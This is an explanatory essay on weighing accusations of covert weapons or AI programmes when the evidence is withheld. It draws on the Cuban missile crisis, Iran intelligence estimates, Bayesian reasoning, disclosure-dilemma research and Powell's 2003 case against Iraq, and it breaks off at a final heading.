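# Accusing a state of a covert weapons or AI programme when the evidence is secret

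## What an accusation of a covert programme claims

A covert programme is development work that a state hides or denies, usually because it would break a treaty or law or provoke a rival. Governments have long accused one another of running such programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and some now make the same charge about artificial intelligence. The accuser usually relies on secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages, agents' reports and satellite images, and withholds most of it. Other governments, courts and the public then have to judge the charge from a summary.

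In October 1962 the United States showed its evidence publicly. On 23 October Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, accused the Soviet Union of putting missiles into Cuba, in a Security Council debate that the Modern History Sourcebook reprints as *Cuban Missile Crisis Debate, 1962*. Two days later he showed the Council photographs taken by U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. Because outsiders could examine this evidence themselves, the case is a useful comparison for the many accusations where they could not.

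In his *UN Security Council Address on Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (1962), Stevenson showed the delegates three photographs of the same ground near San Cristóbal. The first, from late August, showed open countryside. The second, from mid-October, showed a few tents, vehicles and new spur roads. The third, taken 24 hours later, showed seven trailers for missiles with a range of 1,000 miles and four machines for raising them into firing position. Other photographs showed concrete launch pads being built near Guanajay for missiles with a range of about 2,200 miles. Stevenson conceded that no warheads were visible yet. He offered to have an aide explain the photographs in another room, and asked whether the Soviet Union would get Cuba to admit a UN team to the sites. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative, told Moscow in a ciphered telegram of the same day (1962) that he had ridiculed the photographs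 as fabrications. Three days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

Lay viewers could tell less from the photographs than this story suggests. Stevenson told the Council that even an untrained eye could pick out the buildings where crews checked the missiles. But Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officers who had carried prints to allied leaders that week, wrote in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972) that the best of them "conveyed next to nothing in themselves". A layman could make out long cylinders and some things like oil trucks, but only a trained photo-interpreter could tell that a shape like a big tent was the air-conditioned shelter for missile check-out. Every lay viewer also took it on trust that the landscape was Cuban. Kent is the better witness here because Stevenson was arguing a case.

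The allied leaders hardly looked at the pictures. President de Gaulle said that he needed no such evidence, because Kennedy would not have sent a man as eminent as Dean Acheson to misinform him. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at them for a few seconds. André Fontaine, a sceptical writer at *Le Monde*, agreed to believe Kent because Fidel Castro had just complained in public about American overflights, although the complaint confirmed only that the aircraft had flown.

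So most viewers still had to trust someone, even when the evidence was shared. But Stevenson's display also created a risk of being caught in a false claim. He had committed his government to particular objects at places he marked on a map, and if he was wrong, a government with its own interpreters or a UN team visiting the sites could have shown it. The prints that a CIA officer gave the British press on 23 October carried less of that risk. They were sanitised intelligence, which officials release after removing details that could identify its source. The officer had removed the locations and was under instructions not to reveal the number of sites.

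### Activity, purpose and direction

Attribution is a reasoned claim that an activity exists, that it has the alleged purpose, and that a named actor directs it. Accusers tend to treat these as a single claim, but each needs its own proof.

In Cuba the photographs established what the activity was, and the missiles' range went a long way towards establishing its purpose. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the British opposition, had feared that Kennedy was passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons, but by Kent's account he dropped the idea after seeing the evidence of long-range missiles. The photographs showed only what the missiles could hit, which left room for dispute about why they were there. Stevenson complained that the Soviet side had at one point called the weapons defensive, and historians still argue over how far Khrushchev meant to protect Cuba and how far he meant to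 make up for a shortage of missiles that could reach the United States. Stevenson relied on other facts to show that the Soviet Union was directing the activity, namely that the same model had appeared in Moscow parades and that several thousand Soviet military personnel had arrived to operate the weapons.

Missiles are an easy case because they have no civil use, but much of the equipment in a covert programme is dual-use, with both civil and military applications. Suppose that a purchase record and a photograph establish that a state has installed a large fermenter, a steel tank that keeps micro-organisms warm, stirred and fed, in a building it never declared. Makers of vaccines and industrial enzymes need fermenters, and so would anyone growing anthrax in quantity. The photograph is excellent evidence that the tank exists, but it is close to worthless as evidence of what the tank is for.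 To prove its purpose, an accuser has to find out what is growing in the tank, or who ordered it and why. The secrecy is some evidence of a military purpose, but a state may also hide a vaccine plant to protect it from bombers or commercial rivals.

The gap between what outsiders can observe and what the accusation claims is even wider for a data centre. Its power supply and cooling plant are visible from orbit, but the same chips can run a weather model one week and a weapons-design model the next without any change outside the building.

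Iran is a real example of this problem, because a plant that enriches uranium for power reactors can also enrich it for bombs. In August 2002 a dissident group revealed a secret enrichment facility at Natanz, and in March 2003 a private institute published commercial satellite imagery of the construction there. The activity was soon beyond serious dispute, but its purpose was still contested. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) recounts that in November 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) charged that Iran had repeatedly failed to report nuclear material and facilities, but found "no evidence" in the same report that the undeclared work belonged to a weapons programme.

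Four years later the National Intelligence Council (2007), which prepares joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, published the main judgments of an estimate on the same question. Its staff wrote that they did not assume that Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons and had taken full account of the dual-use fuel cycle. *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*, the text as carried by World Politics Review, contains a complete attribution, with activity, direction and purpose in one sentence: until the autumn of 2003, Iranian military entities "were working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons".

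The better-known judgment, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in that same autumn, caused an uproar. A footnote that most readers missed limited "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and covert uranium work, and excluded the declared civil enrichment that the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to stop. Treverton also quotes the agencies' 2005 position that Iran "seeks nuclear weapons". Iran kept enriching uranium at Natanz between the two judgments. The agencies changed their assessment of the weapons effort because of new information that began to arrive in the first half of 2007. Photographs of the enrichment halls could not have shown whether that effort had stopped.

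### Evidence withheld and evidence absent

Intelligence is information that a government collects and assesses for its own decisions. For an outsider, evidence is material they can examine that makes the charge more or less likely to be true. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, instructs analysts in its *Analytic Standards* (2015) to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and from the judgments they base on both. When a government accuses another, it publishes mostly judgments.

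The public version of the National Intelligence Estimate on Iran summarised the key judgments but left out the evidence, as Phillips (2008) pointed out in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a hostile commentary for the Heritage Foundation. The evidence was omitted because Congress had asked for an unclassified summary "consistent with the protection of intelligence sources and methods", as the Federation of American Scientists noted. The summary was nevertheless based on evidence, and according to Treverton the National Intelligence Council had made the collecting agencies formally review each of their sources that the estimate used.

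Evidence is withheld when the accuser has it but does not publish it, and absent when the accuser does not have it either. Readers of a public accusation cannot easily tell which is the case, since officials can write the same confident paragraph from strong or weak evidence, as the American case against Iraq before the 2003 war showed. Readers can just as easily mistake a failure to find evidence for proof that no programme exists. The IAEA's "no evidence" described what its inspectors had found in Iran by November 2003. If the American estimate is right, Iran had been running a weapons programme until about that time, and the inspectors did not have the proof.

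Congress's phrase "sources and methods" covers the people, sensors and techniques that produce intelligence and that disclosure may expose. A government that reveals intelligence to persuade others may lose the source of it, and this disclosure dilemma explains much official silence. But the phrase can be applied broadly, so an outsider cannot infer from its use alone that a fragile source is at stake. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that campaigns and litigates for the release of government records, reported that a federal judge had upheld the CIA's use of the phrase to censor a document that was already public.

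Some sources are less secret than others. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismic stations and other sensors for monitoring another state. The term entered diplomacy with the 1972 arms-control agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's sensors. It is public knowledge that such sensors exist, but not exactly how well they work. They are good at finding silos, test explosions and large buildings. Evidence of what the people inside a building intend is more likely to come from an agent, a defector or an intercepted conversation. For dual-use work, the claim about intent is the most open to dispute, and it often rests on the sources that a government is least willing to show.

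### What a stated confidence level means

Agencies often publish a confidence level in place of the evidence. In American usage, confidence is separate from likelihood, which is the chance that something has happened or will happen. ODNI assigns a range to each term for likelihood, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the subject. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

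Confidence levels can show which parts of an accusation are strong and which are weak. In the Iran text that World Politics Review published, the agencies had high confidence that the halt in the weapons work lasted at least several years. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the work they knew about was the entire programme, citing gaps in the intelligence.

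*Time for a Change*, a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University that ODNI released in 2024, found that most agencies accepted the three confidence levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed on the criteria for them. All put the most weight on sourcing. Some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default. The paper also questioned whether confidence and likelihood can be separated as cleanly as the rules assume. It gave the example of an analyst who calls an invasion almost certain but admits to low confidence in that judgment, a combination it considered nonsensical.

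"High confidence" is therefore the agency's opinion of its own material and does not convert into a percentage. Someone who cannot see the material has to decide how much to trust that opinion.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability from the eighteenth century, gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. In odds form it is a single multiplication:

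posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the accusation before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. Zlotnick explained the rule with poker chips in *A Theorem for Prediction*, an article for intelligence analysts. One box holds 60 per cent red chips and 40 per cent blue, and the other holds the reverse. A gambler has one box but does not know which, so the odds are even. The probability of drawing a red chip is 0.6 from the mostly red box and 0.4 from the other, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. One red chip therefore changes the odds on the mostly red box to 1.5 to 1. If the gambler puts each chip back before drawing again, every further red chip multiplies the odds by 1.5 and every blue chip divides them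 by 1.5. After twelve red chips and eight blue, the odds are about 5 to 1.

The fermenter shows why the "if it is false" half matters. If every weapons plant and every vaccine plant has a fermenter, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even the sharpest photograph of the tank does not change the odds that the plant makes weapons. Now suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of weapons plants and 20 per cent of vaccine plants would have a certain kind of dryer. Finding the dryer multiplies the odds by four, so someone who began at 1 to 9 (10 per cent) should move to 4 to 9 (about 31 per cent).

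In 1967 the CIA tried the method on the Cuban missile crisis. Its analysts replayed the evidence from 1962, stopping just before the missiles were discovered. They started in January with odds of 1 to 10 that Moscow would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba. The odds rose to 1 to 3 by mid-September and were even by the end of the first week of October, before any U-2 had photographed a missile site. The nine months of evidence therefore had a combined likelihood ratio of ten.

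No single item in the two extracts that Zlotnick prints changed the odds much. In one, a Cuban, by one account Che Guevara, had reportedly boasted that in September Cuba would be the "buckle" in a belt of bases like NATO's. The analysts gave the boast a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the report a reliability of 0.5. Their model used the reliability as an exponent, so the boast multiplied the odds by the square root of 1.5, about 1.2. Refugee reports of missiles were harder to weigh, because an analyst who already doubts the missiles will rate the refugees as unreliable, letting the conclusion influence the weight given to the evidence. Zlotnick avoided this by asking only how much more often such unverified reports would turn up if missiles were coming than if they were not. Before 1962 more than 200 agent and refugee reports had alleged missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed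 none of them, which suggests a ratio not far above 1.

The analysts of 1967 already knew the outcome, which may have influenced their ratios. People without hindsight seem to err in the other direction. University of Michigan students who judged invented war scenarios gave likelihood ratios that implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, but they typically settled on 2 to 1.

Zlotnick worried most about the starting odds, which may be little more than intuition and which dominate the result when there are few separate pieces of evidence. If an analyst had started 1962 with odds of 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10, and accepted every likelihood ratio in the CIA's replay, the odds in October would still have been ten to one against the missiles.

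## Why states keep the evidence secret

A government that has caught another breaking a rule usually wants others to know, because it needs their votes, sanctions or military help. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the accuser's potential gains "incrimination benefits". They set these against "adaptation costs", the harm an accuser suffers when others change their behaviour after learning what it knows. A disclosure dilemma exists only when both are present, because a government keeps quiet if it has nothing to gain from an accusation and publishes if it has nothing to lose. Companies face the same choice when they can prove a trade complaint only by showing competitors their accounts.

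### What disclosure costs

The most direct harm from publishing intelligence is the loss of its source. In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson describe how this happens. If a published fact could have come from only one informant, the target may expel, imprison or kill that person. People who read a transcript of their own telephone call will switch channels. A target that sees a satellite photograph of its site learns that someone is watching, and can cover or move what is there. New sources are expensive, and the old one might have kept reporting on other subjects for years.

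In October 1962 the United States revealed the source it had less to lose by revealing. Stevenson's photographs came from U-2 aircraft, which the Soviet Union already knew about, having shot one down in 1960. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, the world learned only later that Washington and London were also relying on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence. The secrecy did not save Penkovsky, whom the Soviet authorities arrested three days before Stevenson showed the photographs and executed in 1963.

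CIA officials thought that disclosing even the photographs had harmed American intelligence. Carnegie and Carson quote a memorandum of March 1963 warning that American intelligence had revealed so much about its workings that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Later that month the agency's director circulated a damage assessment concluding that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. These officials had a professional interest in secrecy, and the quoted passages give no example of a Soviet countermeasure. But they were writing privately, for colleagues who could check the claim.

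The accused state can also adapt by hiding or destroying what the evidence shows. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs. According to David Scheffer, an American diplomat who worked on war crimes, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, the release alerted Serbian leaders, who went back to the mass graves, destroyed them and scattered the remains. Other governments learn from such releases too. If a government planning a secret nuclear plant sees satellite photographs of another country's, it has a reason to build underground.

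An accused state that learns how it is being watched may leave the exposed channel open and use it to deceive the accuser. An article in Asia Times on Western disclosures about Ukraine noted that Russia could tighten its communications or use the sources of the leaks to pass on false information. Such deception may hurt the accuser more than losing the source, because its analysts may go on trusting the source.

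Rivals also learn what the accuser can and cannot see. If an accuser names three secret workshops and the accused has five, the accused knows which two are still safe and can move its work there. In 1962 the CIA kept the number of missile sites in Cuba from the British press. That number would have helped Moscow work out how many sites the Americans had missed. The same concern can apply to agencies' analysis of public sources. The Federation of American Scientists called for agencies to release far more of this analysis, but accepted that they might withhold some of it because it would reveal a specific target of collection.

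A state could publish its conclusion without the details, but Carnegie and Carson object that this removes much of the benefit of disclosure. A peacekeeping mission told only that somebody has broken a ceasefire cannot check the claim or look for more evidence. The audience also knows that the accuser has a stake in the outcome. Carnegie and Carson quote the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thought it reasonable for the recipient of such a claim "to suspect that they are being manipulated".

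### A rule for deciding

Carnegie and Carson expect states to share information when the incrimination benefits exceed the adaptation costs. In a simple form, an accuser should disclose when

(p1 − p0) × V > q × L

Here p1 is the chance that other states act if they see the evidence, and p0 is the chance that they act without seeing it. V is the value to the accuser if they act, q is the chance that the accuser loses the source by disclosing the evidence, and L is the value of the source to the accuser.

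Suppose other states have a 30 per cent chance of imposing sanctions on the accuser's word alone and a 60 per cent chance if they see the evidence. The accuser values sanctions at 100 and its intelligence source at 80, and has a 50 per cent chance of losing the source if it publishes. The expected gain from publishing is (0.6 − 0.3) × 100 = 30 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 80 = 40, so the accuser should withhold the evidence, even though publishing it would double the chance of sanctions.

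How much a state gains by showing its evidence depends on how much the evidence changes what others do. During the Cuban missile crisis, de Gaulle told the Americans that he needed no photographs. France was already almost as likely to back them as it would have been after seeing the prints, so showing them gained almost nothing. An accuser with trusting allies therefore has less reason to show its evidence than one that everybody doubts.

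Only the extra risk that disclosure creates should count towards q. Carnegie and Carson note that disclosure does little harm if the accused already knows about the source, if the information will leak anyway, or if the accused cannot adapt. For example, a state that learns a satellite is watching its plant may lack the money to move the plant underground.

An accuser can also show the evidence in confidence to selected governments, or to an international organisation that can keep secrets. Fewer people see it, so suppose p1 falls to 0.5 and the chance of losing the source falls to 0.1. The expected gain is now 20 and the expected loss 8, so the accuser should share the evidence. With these numbers, public disclosure would be better only if its chance of losing the source were below 22.5 per cent.

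An accuser can share raw intelligence confidentially with governments it trusts, but those may not be the governments it has to persuade. In Carnegie and Carson's example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board. A discreet organisation can examine the evidence on behalf of all of them. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it strengthened its protection of secrets.

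In practice, all these figures are guesses, and an agency that wants to protect its source can easily guess high for q and L. The rule also assumes that any reaction by other states to the evidence will help the accuser.

### When publicity would weaken the rule

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing a violation sometimes encourages more violations, through two mechanisms. Under the "pessimism mechanism", states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and conclude that they would suffer less disgrace if they cheated too. Under the "threat mechanism", a neighbour or enemy of the violator learns that it is in danger and arms in response.

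The model has three states: a violator, an enforcer that can see whether the violator has broken the rule, and a third state that cannot. If the enforcer publicises the violation, the violator must either give way or accept punishment, and the third state then decides whether to keep to the rule. Under the model's assumptions, the enforcer conceals the violation only if the violator would not give way and the third state would keep to the rule unless it learned of the violation. In every other case the enforcer publicises it, partly because concealment has disadvantages for the enforcer and others may discover it later.

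This adds another expected loss to the decision rule. Suppose, again for illustration, that publicity has a 25 per cent chance of provoking a neighbour to start its own programme, and that the accuser would count this as a loss of 160. The expected loss is 40, which exceeds the gain of 30 even if the source is completely safe.

Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on 13 clandestine nuclear programmes from the late 1960s onwards, with the United States as the enforcer. They used declassified documents to establish what American officials expected at the time.

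| Officials' view of the risk that others would follow | Violator likely to give way | Violator unlikely to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Algeria, Libya | Argentina, Brazil |
| High | Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

According to their coding, the United States concealed what it knew about the five programmes in the bottom right-hand cell and publicised what it knew about the other eight, as the theory predicts.

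The Israeli case has the best evidence of motive. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to force Israel to give it up. His staff feared that Arab states would seek a Soviet nuclear guarantee until they could build their own weapons. State Department officials warned in a paper that if Israel's capability became known, other countries would be less likely to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. In July 1969 Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Two months later Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon. In return, Nixon probably promised to stop pressing Israel to join the treaty. A newspaper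 reported the arsenal in 1970, but American officials still hoped that enough doubt would remain to restrain other states.

Brazil was just as unlikely to give in to pressure. But American officials saw only an intermittent rivalry between Brazil and Argentina, so they did not hide what they knew. In South Korea's case, in 1975, they feared that Japan and North Korea would react, but they expected pressure to work because South Korea depended on American trade, loans, military aid and protection. South Korea suspended talks on a plant for extracting plutonium in January 1976 and suspended its formal weapons programme that December.

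A perfect score on 13 cases is less impressive than it sounds, because the study's definition of "publicise" includes private briefings to other governments and authorised leaks. American officials thought it unwise to criticise South Korea openly, so they quietly consulted its potential nuclear suppliers and let newspapers quote unnamed officials. Carnegie and Carson count this as publicity, although nobody had made a formal public accusation. The 13 cases also involve only one enforcer and one kind of weapon. Kissinger's memoranda are stronger evidence than the count, since he gave his reasons in papers he did not expect outsiders to read.

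Hiding violations can also damage the rule in the long run. Once states know that the enforcer hides some violations, they can no longer take its silence as reassurance, and some may arm on suspicion alone. The enforcer cannot credibly promise to reveal everything, because it will be tempted to hide any new violation that it cannot reverse.

### Allies, bargains and weak evidence

Governments are also reluctant to accuse their allies. American laws of the 1970s required sanctions against states that pursued nuclear weapons, so publicly acknowledging an ally's programme could oblige Washington to punish it. Carnegie and Carson doubt that this explains the overall pattern, because the United States also concealed the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies. They concede that it helps explain the silence about Pakistan, but consider that case overdetermined, meaning that several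 causes would each have been enough to produce the silence. Their draft chapter argues that adaptation costs can also explain why the United States stayed silent about Pakistan in 1978. So even with the records open, it is hard to tell whether officials were protecting a source, an ally or the rule against proliferation.

A government may also keep evidence secret as part of a bargain. It may get more by telling the accused privately what it knows, since the accused can then back down without public humiliation. But helping to keep the secret can give the accused leverage, because, as Carnegie and Carson note, a state whose programme Washington was helping to hide could threaten to announce it.

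In February 2024 American officials gave several of these reasons for having kept quiet about intelligence that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. Representative Mike Turner, chair of the House intelligence committee, had spoken publicly of a serious threat, and the press reports that followed put pressure on the White House to confirm the intelligence, as SpaceNews reported. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2024) the next day, national security spokesman John Kirby said that the intelligence agencies had serious concerns about a broad declassification and thought that starting with private diplomacy could be much more effective than immediate publicity. A further remark by Kirby, reported by CBS News (2024), suggests another reason, which is that an earlier accusation would have rested on weaker evidence. He said that the government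 had known of the Russian project for many months, if not years, but that the agencies had become more confident about how Russia was pursuing it only in recent weeks.

A government with weak evidence has an obvious reason to keep the details secret. Outsiders who read the reports might find that the case rests on one informant, or that some of the agencies disagree. A government can hide such doubts by publishing selectively. According to Dudding's *Spinning Secrets*, the American administration did this before the Iraq war by cutting all the dissents from the public summary of its intelligence.

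Some secrecy has no particular purpose. A 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, found that US intelligence agencies have historically tended to classify almost anything they receive, even when the public already knows it. An official who withholds a document may simply be following this habit.

### Disclosure as pressure

Governments sometimes publish intelligence because they want the accused state to adapt. *Coercive Disclosure* (Riemer and Sobelman, 2023) describes the deliberate release of intelligence as a form of coercion, alongside military force and economic sanctions. Disclosure can force an adversary that knows it is being watched to change its plans. It can also lead foreign governments or the adversary's own public to put pressure on it.

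One of Carnegie and Carson's two cases is Israel's campaign, which began in 2017, against the missile manufacturing programme of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the UN General Assembly a picture of Beirut on which he had marked three alleged missile sites. Carnegie and Carson count adaptation as a drawback, but if Hezbollah abandons a site because Israel has named it, Israel gets the result it wanted. That adaptation is therefore a benefit in the decision rule, although Israel may still lose a source.

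The other case began with the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist, in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. In November President Erdoğan of Turkey confirmed that recordings related to the killing existed and said that officials from Saudi Arabia, the United States, Germany, France and Britain had listened to them. Turkey had still not published the audio when Riemer and Sobelman wrote. So Turkey put public pressure on Saudi Arabia with evidence that only other governments had heard. Riemer and Sobelman found that such campaigns can fail, or work only in part, against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public and international pressure.

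Western governments have disclosed intelligence more often in recent years. Dylan and Maguire's *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (2022) traces a continuing American and British disclosure campaign back to January 2017, when the American agencies publicly attributed interference in the 2016 election to Russia. It adds that states have sometimes collected intelligence specifically to influence outside audiences. A government that plans to publish from the start can choose a source it is willing to lose. *Intelligence and Strategic Communication* (2025), from the research centre NATO StratCom COE, also identifies a trend towards disclosure, and lists deterrence and attribution among the purposes of disclosure.

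Gioe and Morrell, two critics of disclosing intelligence, propose that American officials do so only after the director of national intelligence has certified that the risk to sources is minimal, according to Lawfare. They also fear that using intelligence as a weapon could damage the agencies' reputation for objectivity. But as governments disclose intelligence more often, outsiders may be more likely to wonder why they have withheld the evidence in a particular case.

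### One excuse for strong and weak cases

States usually say that disclosure would endanger sources and methods, a claim outsiders can seldom check. Carnegie and Carson give an example from trade. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to hand over details of its firms' input costs, which were central to the dispute, saying that the figures would help the firms' competitors. Neither the European Union nor anyone else could tell whether the figures were commercially sensitive or South Korea was hiding evidence of wrongdoing.

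Accusers with secret intelligence create the same problem. Under the decision rule, the government in the first example withholds its strong evidence from a fragile source because the gain of 30 is smaller than the loss of 40. A second government might have only one ambiguous intercept, which would raise the chance of sanctions from 30 to 35 per cent, a gain of 5. Its source is also worth 80 but runs only a 10 per cent risk, an expected loss of 8, so this government withholds too. Both say that they cannot show the evidence without endangering a source. This is true even for the second government, because publication would put its source at some risk.

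## How much an accusation without evidence should persuade

An unsupported accusation is still evidence. Governments are more likely to accuse a state that has a covert programme than one that has none, so an accusation should make a listener at least slightly more confident that the programme exists. By Bayes' rule, how much more confident depends on how often this accuser would make the same accusation if it were false.

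In an illustrative case, 20 of 100 suspected states have a covert programme, so before any accusation a listener should put the chance that a given state has one at 20 per cent. The accuser charges 90 per cent of the guilty states, which is 18 of them. If it also charges 30 per cent of the 80 innocent states, it makes 24 false accusations. Then 18 of the 42 accused states are guilty, and an accusation should raise the listener's estimate to 43 per cent. If the accuser charges only 5 per cent of the innocent states, it makes 4 false accusations. Then 18 of the 22 accused states are guilty, and an accusation should raise the estimate to 82 per cent.

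Even if an accuser never missed a real programme, the two results would rise only to 45 and 83 per cent. A listener should therefore worry mostly about false charges, whether they are lies or mistakes. Fear of exposure discourages lies, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a 1982 model that cheap talk can still inform the listener, but that it informs less as the two sides' interests diverge. A government that wants sanctions on a rival whatever the rival is doing would accuse it as readily if it were innocent as if it were guilty, so a listener who thought there was a 20 per cent chance of guilt before the accusation should still think so afterwards. If the same government accuses a close ally or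 a big customer, its word deserves more weight, because it would have preferred not to make the accusation.

A costly signal is an act that would do a speaker more harm than good if their claim were false. Suppose a government would gain 50 from a false accusation and lose 200 if others exposed the lie. It would then benefit from lying, on average, only if the chance of exposure were below 25 per cent.

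Part of that loss is reputation, because a government caught making a false accusation will find others harder to persuade next time. This is a weak deterrent if the officials responsible expect to leave office before anyone can check the accusation, or if they want a particular outcome more than they want to be believed later.

Legislators can also punish a false charge, and some of them can read the secret evidence, but they have to read it in time. Congress received the American agencies' full estimate on Iraq, including dissents, in October 2002, shortly before it voted to authorise force. According to later press accounts, few members read beyond the summary. The Senate intelligence committee published a detailed critique in July 2004, sixteen months after the invasion.

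The risk of being proved wrong deters an accuser only if the accuser would accept some finding as disproof. At the UN Security Council's *4701st meeting* (2003), for example, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, said that Iraq had hidden its chemical weapons work inside civilian industry, as "infrastructure with a built-in alibi", and that inspections would be unlikely to turn up anything prohibited. Inspectors could hardly refute this accusation, because on that view a guilty Iraq would pass an inspection as easily as an innocent one.

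### Powell's case against Iraq

Powell spoke for about 90 minutes on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the American-led invasion. He played three intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs, but much of his case relied on informants he did not name. He told the Council that he had solid sources for every statement, and added, "These are not assertions." But most of his statements were still assertions to anyone who could not question the sources.

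Powell's most vivid charge was that Iraq made biological weapons in factories mounted on trucks and railway wagons. He said an Iraqi chemical engineer had supervised one of these factories and had been there in 1998 when an accident killed twelve technicians. He also said three other informants had corroborated the engineer's account. He showed detailed drawings of the vehicles, but artists had based them on the informants' descriptions, and he had no photograph of a real one.

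The engineer was the defector code-named Curveball, and he had invented the story. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study*, the work of an inquiry that President Bush appointed after the war, found that virtually all the agencies' information on the mobile factories came from him. The National Security Archive notes that the CIA had obtained it only indirectly. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, the engineer had said that Iraq built seven production units. Powell presented this one defector's unverified claim to the Council as fact, saying "we know" that Iraq had at least seven.

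The corroboration was no better, since it included material from another informant whom officials had formally discredited almost a year before the speech. People inside the agencies also had serious doubts about Curveball, but nobody told Powell about them while he was trying to remove questionable material from his text.

Powell was more candid about the aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. He said that most American experts thought the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but that other experts and the Iraqis said they were bodies for artillery rockets. He did not tell the Council that these other experts included the Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, and his own department's intelligence bureau.

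The dissenters had the better case. The tubes had the same alloy and exact dimensions as those in the 81-millimetre rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They would have made such inefficient centrifuge rotors that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The army analysts who thought the tubes unsuitable for rockets did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

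CIA analysts also dismissed Iraq's talk of rockets as a cover story. Analysts who treat an innocent explanation as a further sign of guilt will accuse almost any innocent state that has bought suspicious-looking equipment, so their accusations are weak evidence. The Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tube purchases, though it noted some inconsistencies. Iraq had used less precise tubes in these rockets before, had considered making the rocket bodies of steel, and just before the war was accepting lower-quality tubes made in Iraq while still trying to buy precise ones abroad.

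The Council could hear the intercepts for itself. In the first, two officers worried that inspectors would see a "modified vehicle", and one assured the other that his men had evacuated everything. In the second, from 30 January, headquarters told an officer in the field to inspect scrap and abandoned areas for forbidden ammunition and then destroy the message. When Powell read this back, he changed the order to say that the officer was "to clear out all of the areas" and make sure nothing was there. Those words were not in the translation his delegation had just put on the screen.

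That change matters because Iraq had promised ten days earlier to search for more of the empty chemical warheads that inspectors had found. If Iraq was keeping its promise, we would expect an order to inspect scrapyards, whereas an order to clear them out suggests concealment. The instruction to destroy the message is suspicious either way. In the third tape, a commander told a captain to remove the expression "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Powell said this confirmed that Iraq had nerve agents, but an army without them might also remove the term for fear of being bombed. Even if the recordings were genuine and the translations accurate, they could leave open whether Iraq had banned weapons.

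The satellite photographs were just as ambiguous. Powell admitted that the United States did not know precisely what Iraq was moving in the photographed trucks. On 14 February Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the Council that the movement of munitions at one site could as easily have been routine.

Powell left out President Bush's accusation, made eight days earlier, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Several governments had given the IAEA documents that appeared to record a sale by Niger. The agency's experts compared the form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from the Nigerien government. On 7 March its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the documents were "not authentic".

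The CIA's internal memorandum *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days later, did not dispute the finding and noted that American officials had expressed concern about the documents when they handed them over in February. Britain maintained that it had separate evidence of an Iraqi approach to Niger, and a later British inquiry accepted this, but the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. The forgeries were exposed less than two weeks before the war began, and their exposure did not prevent it.

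### The Council's answer

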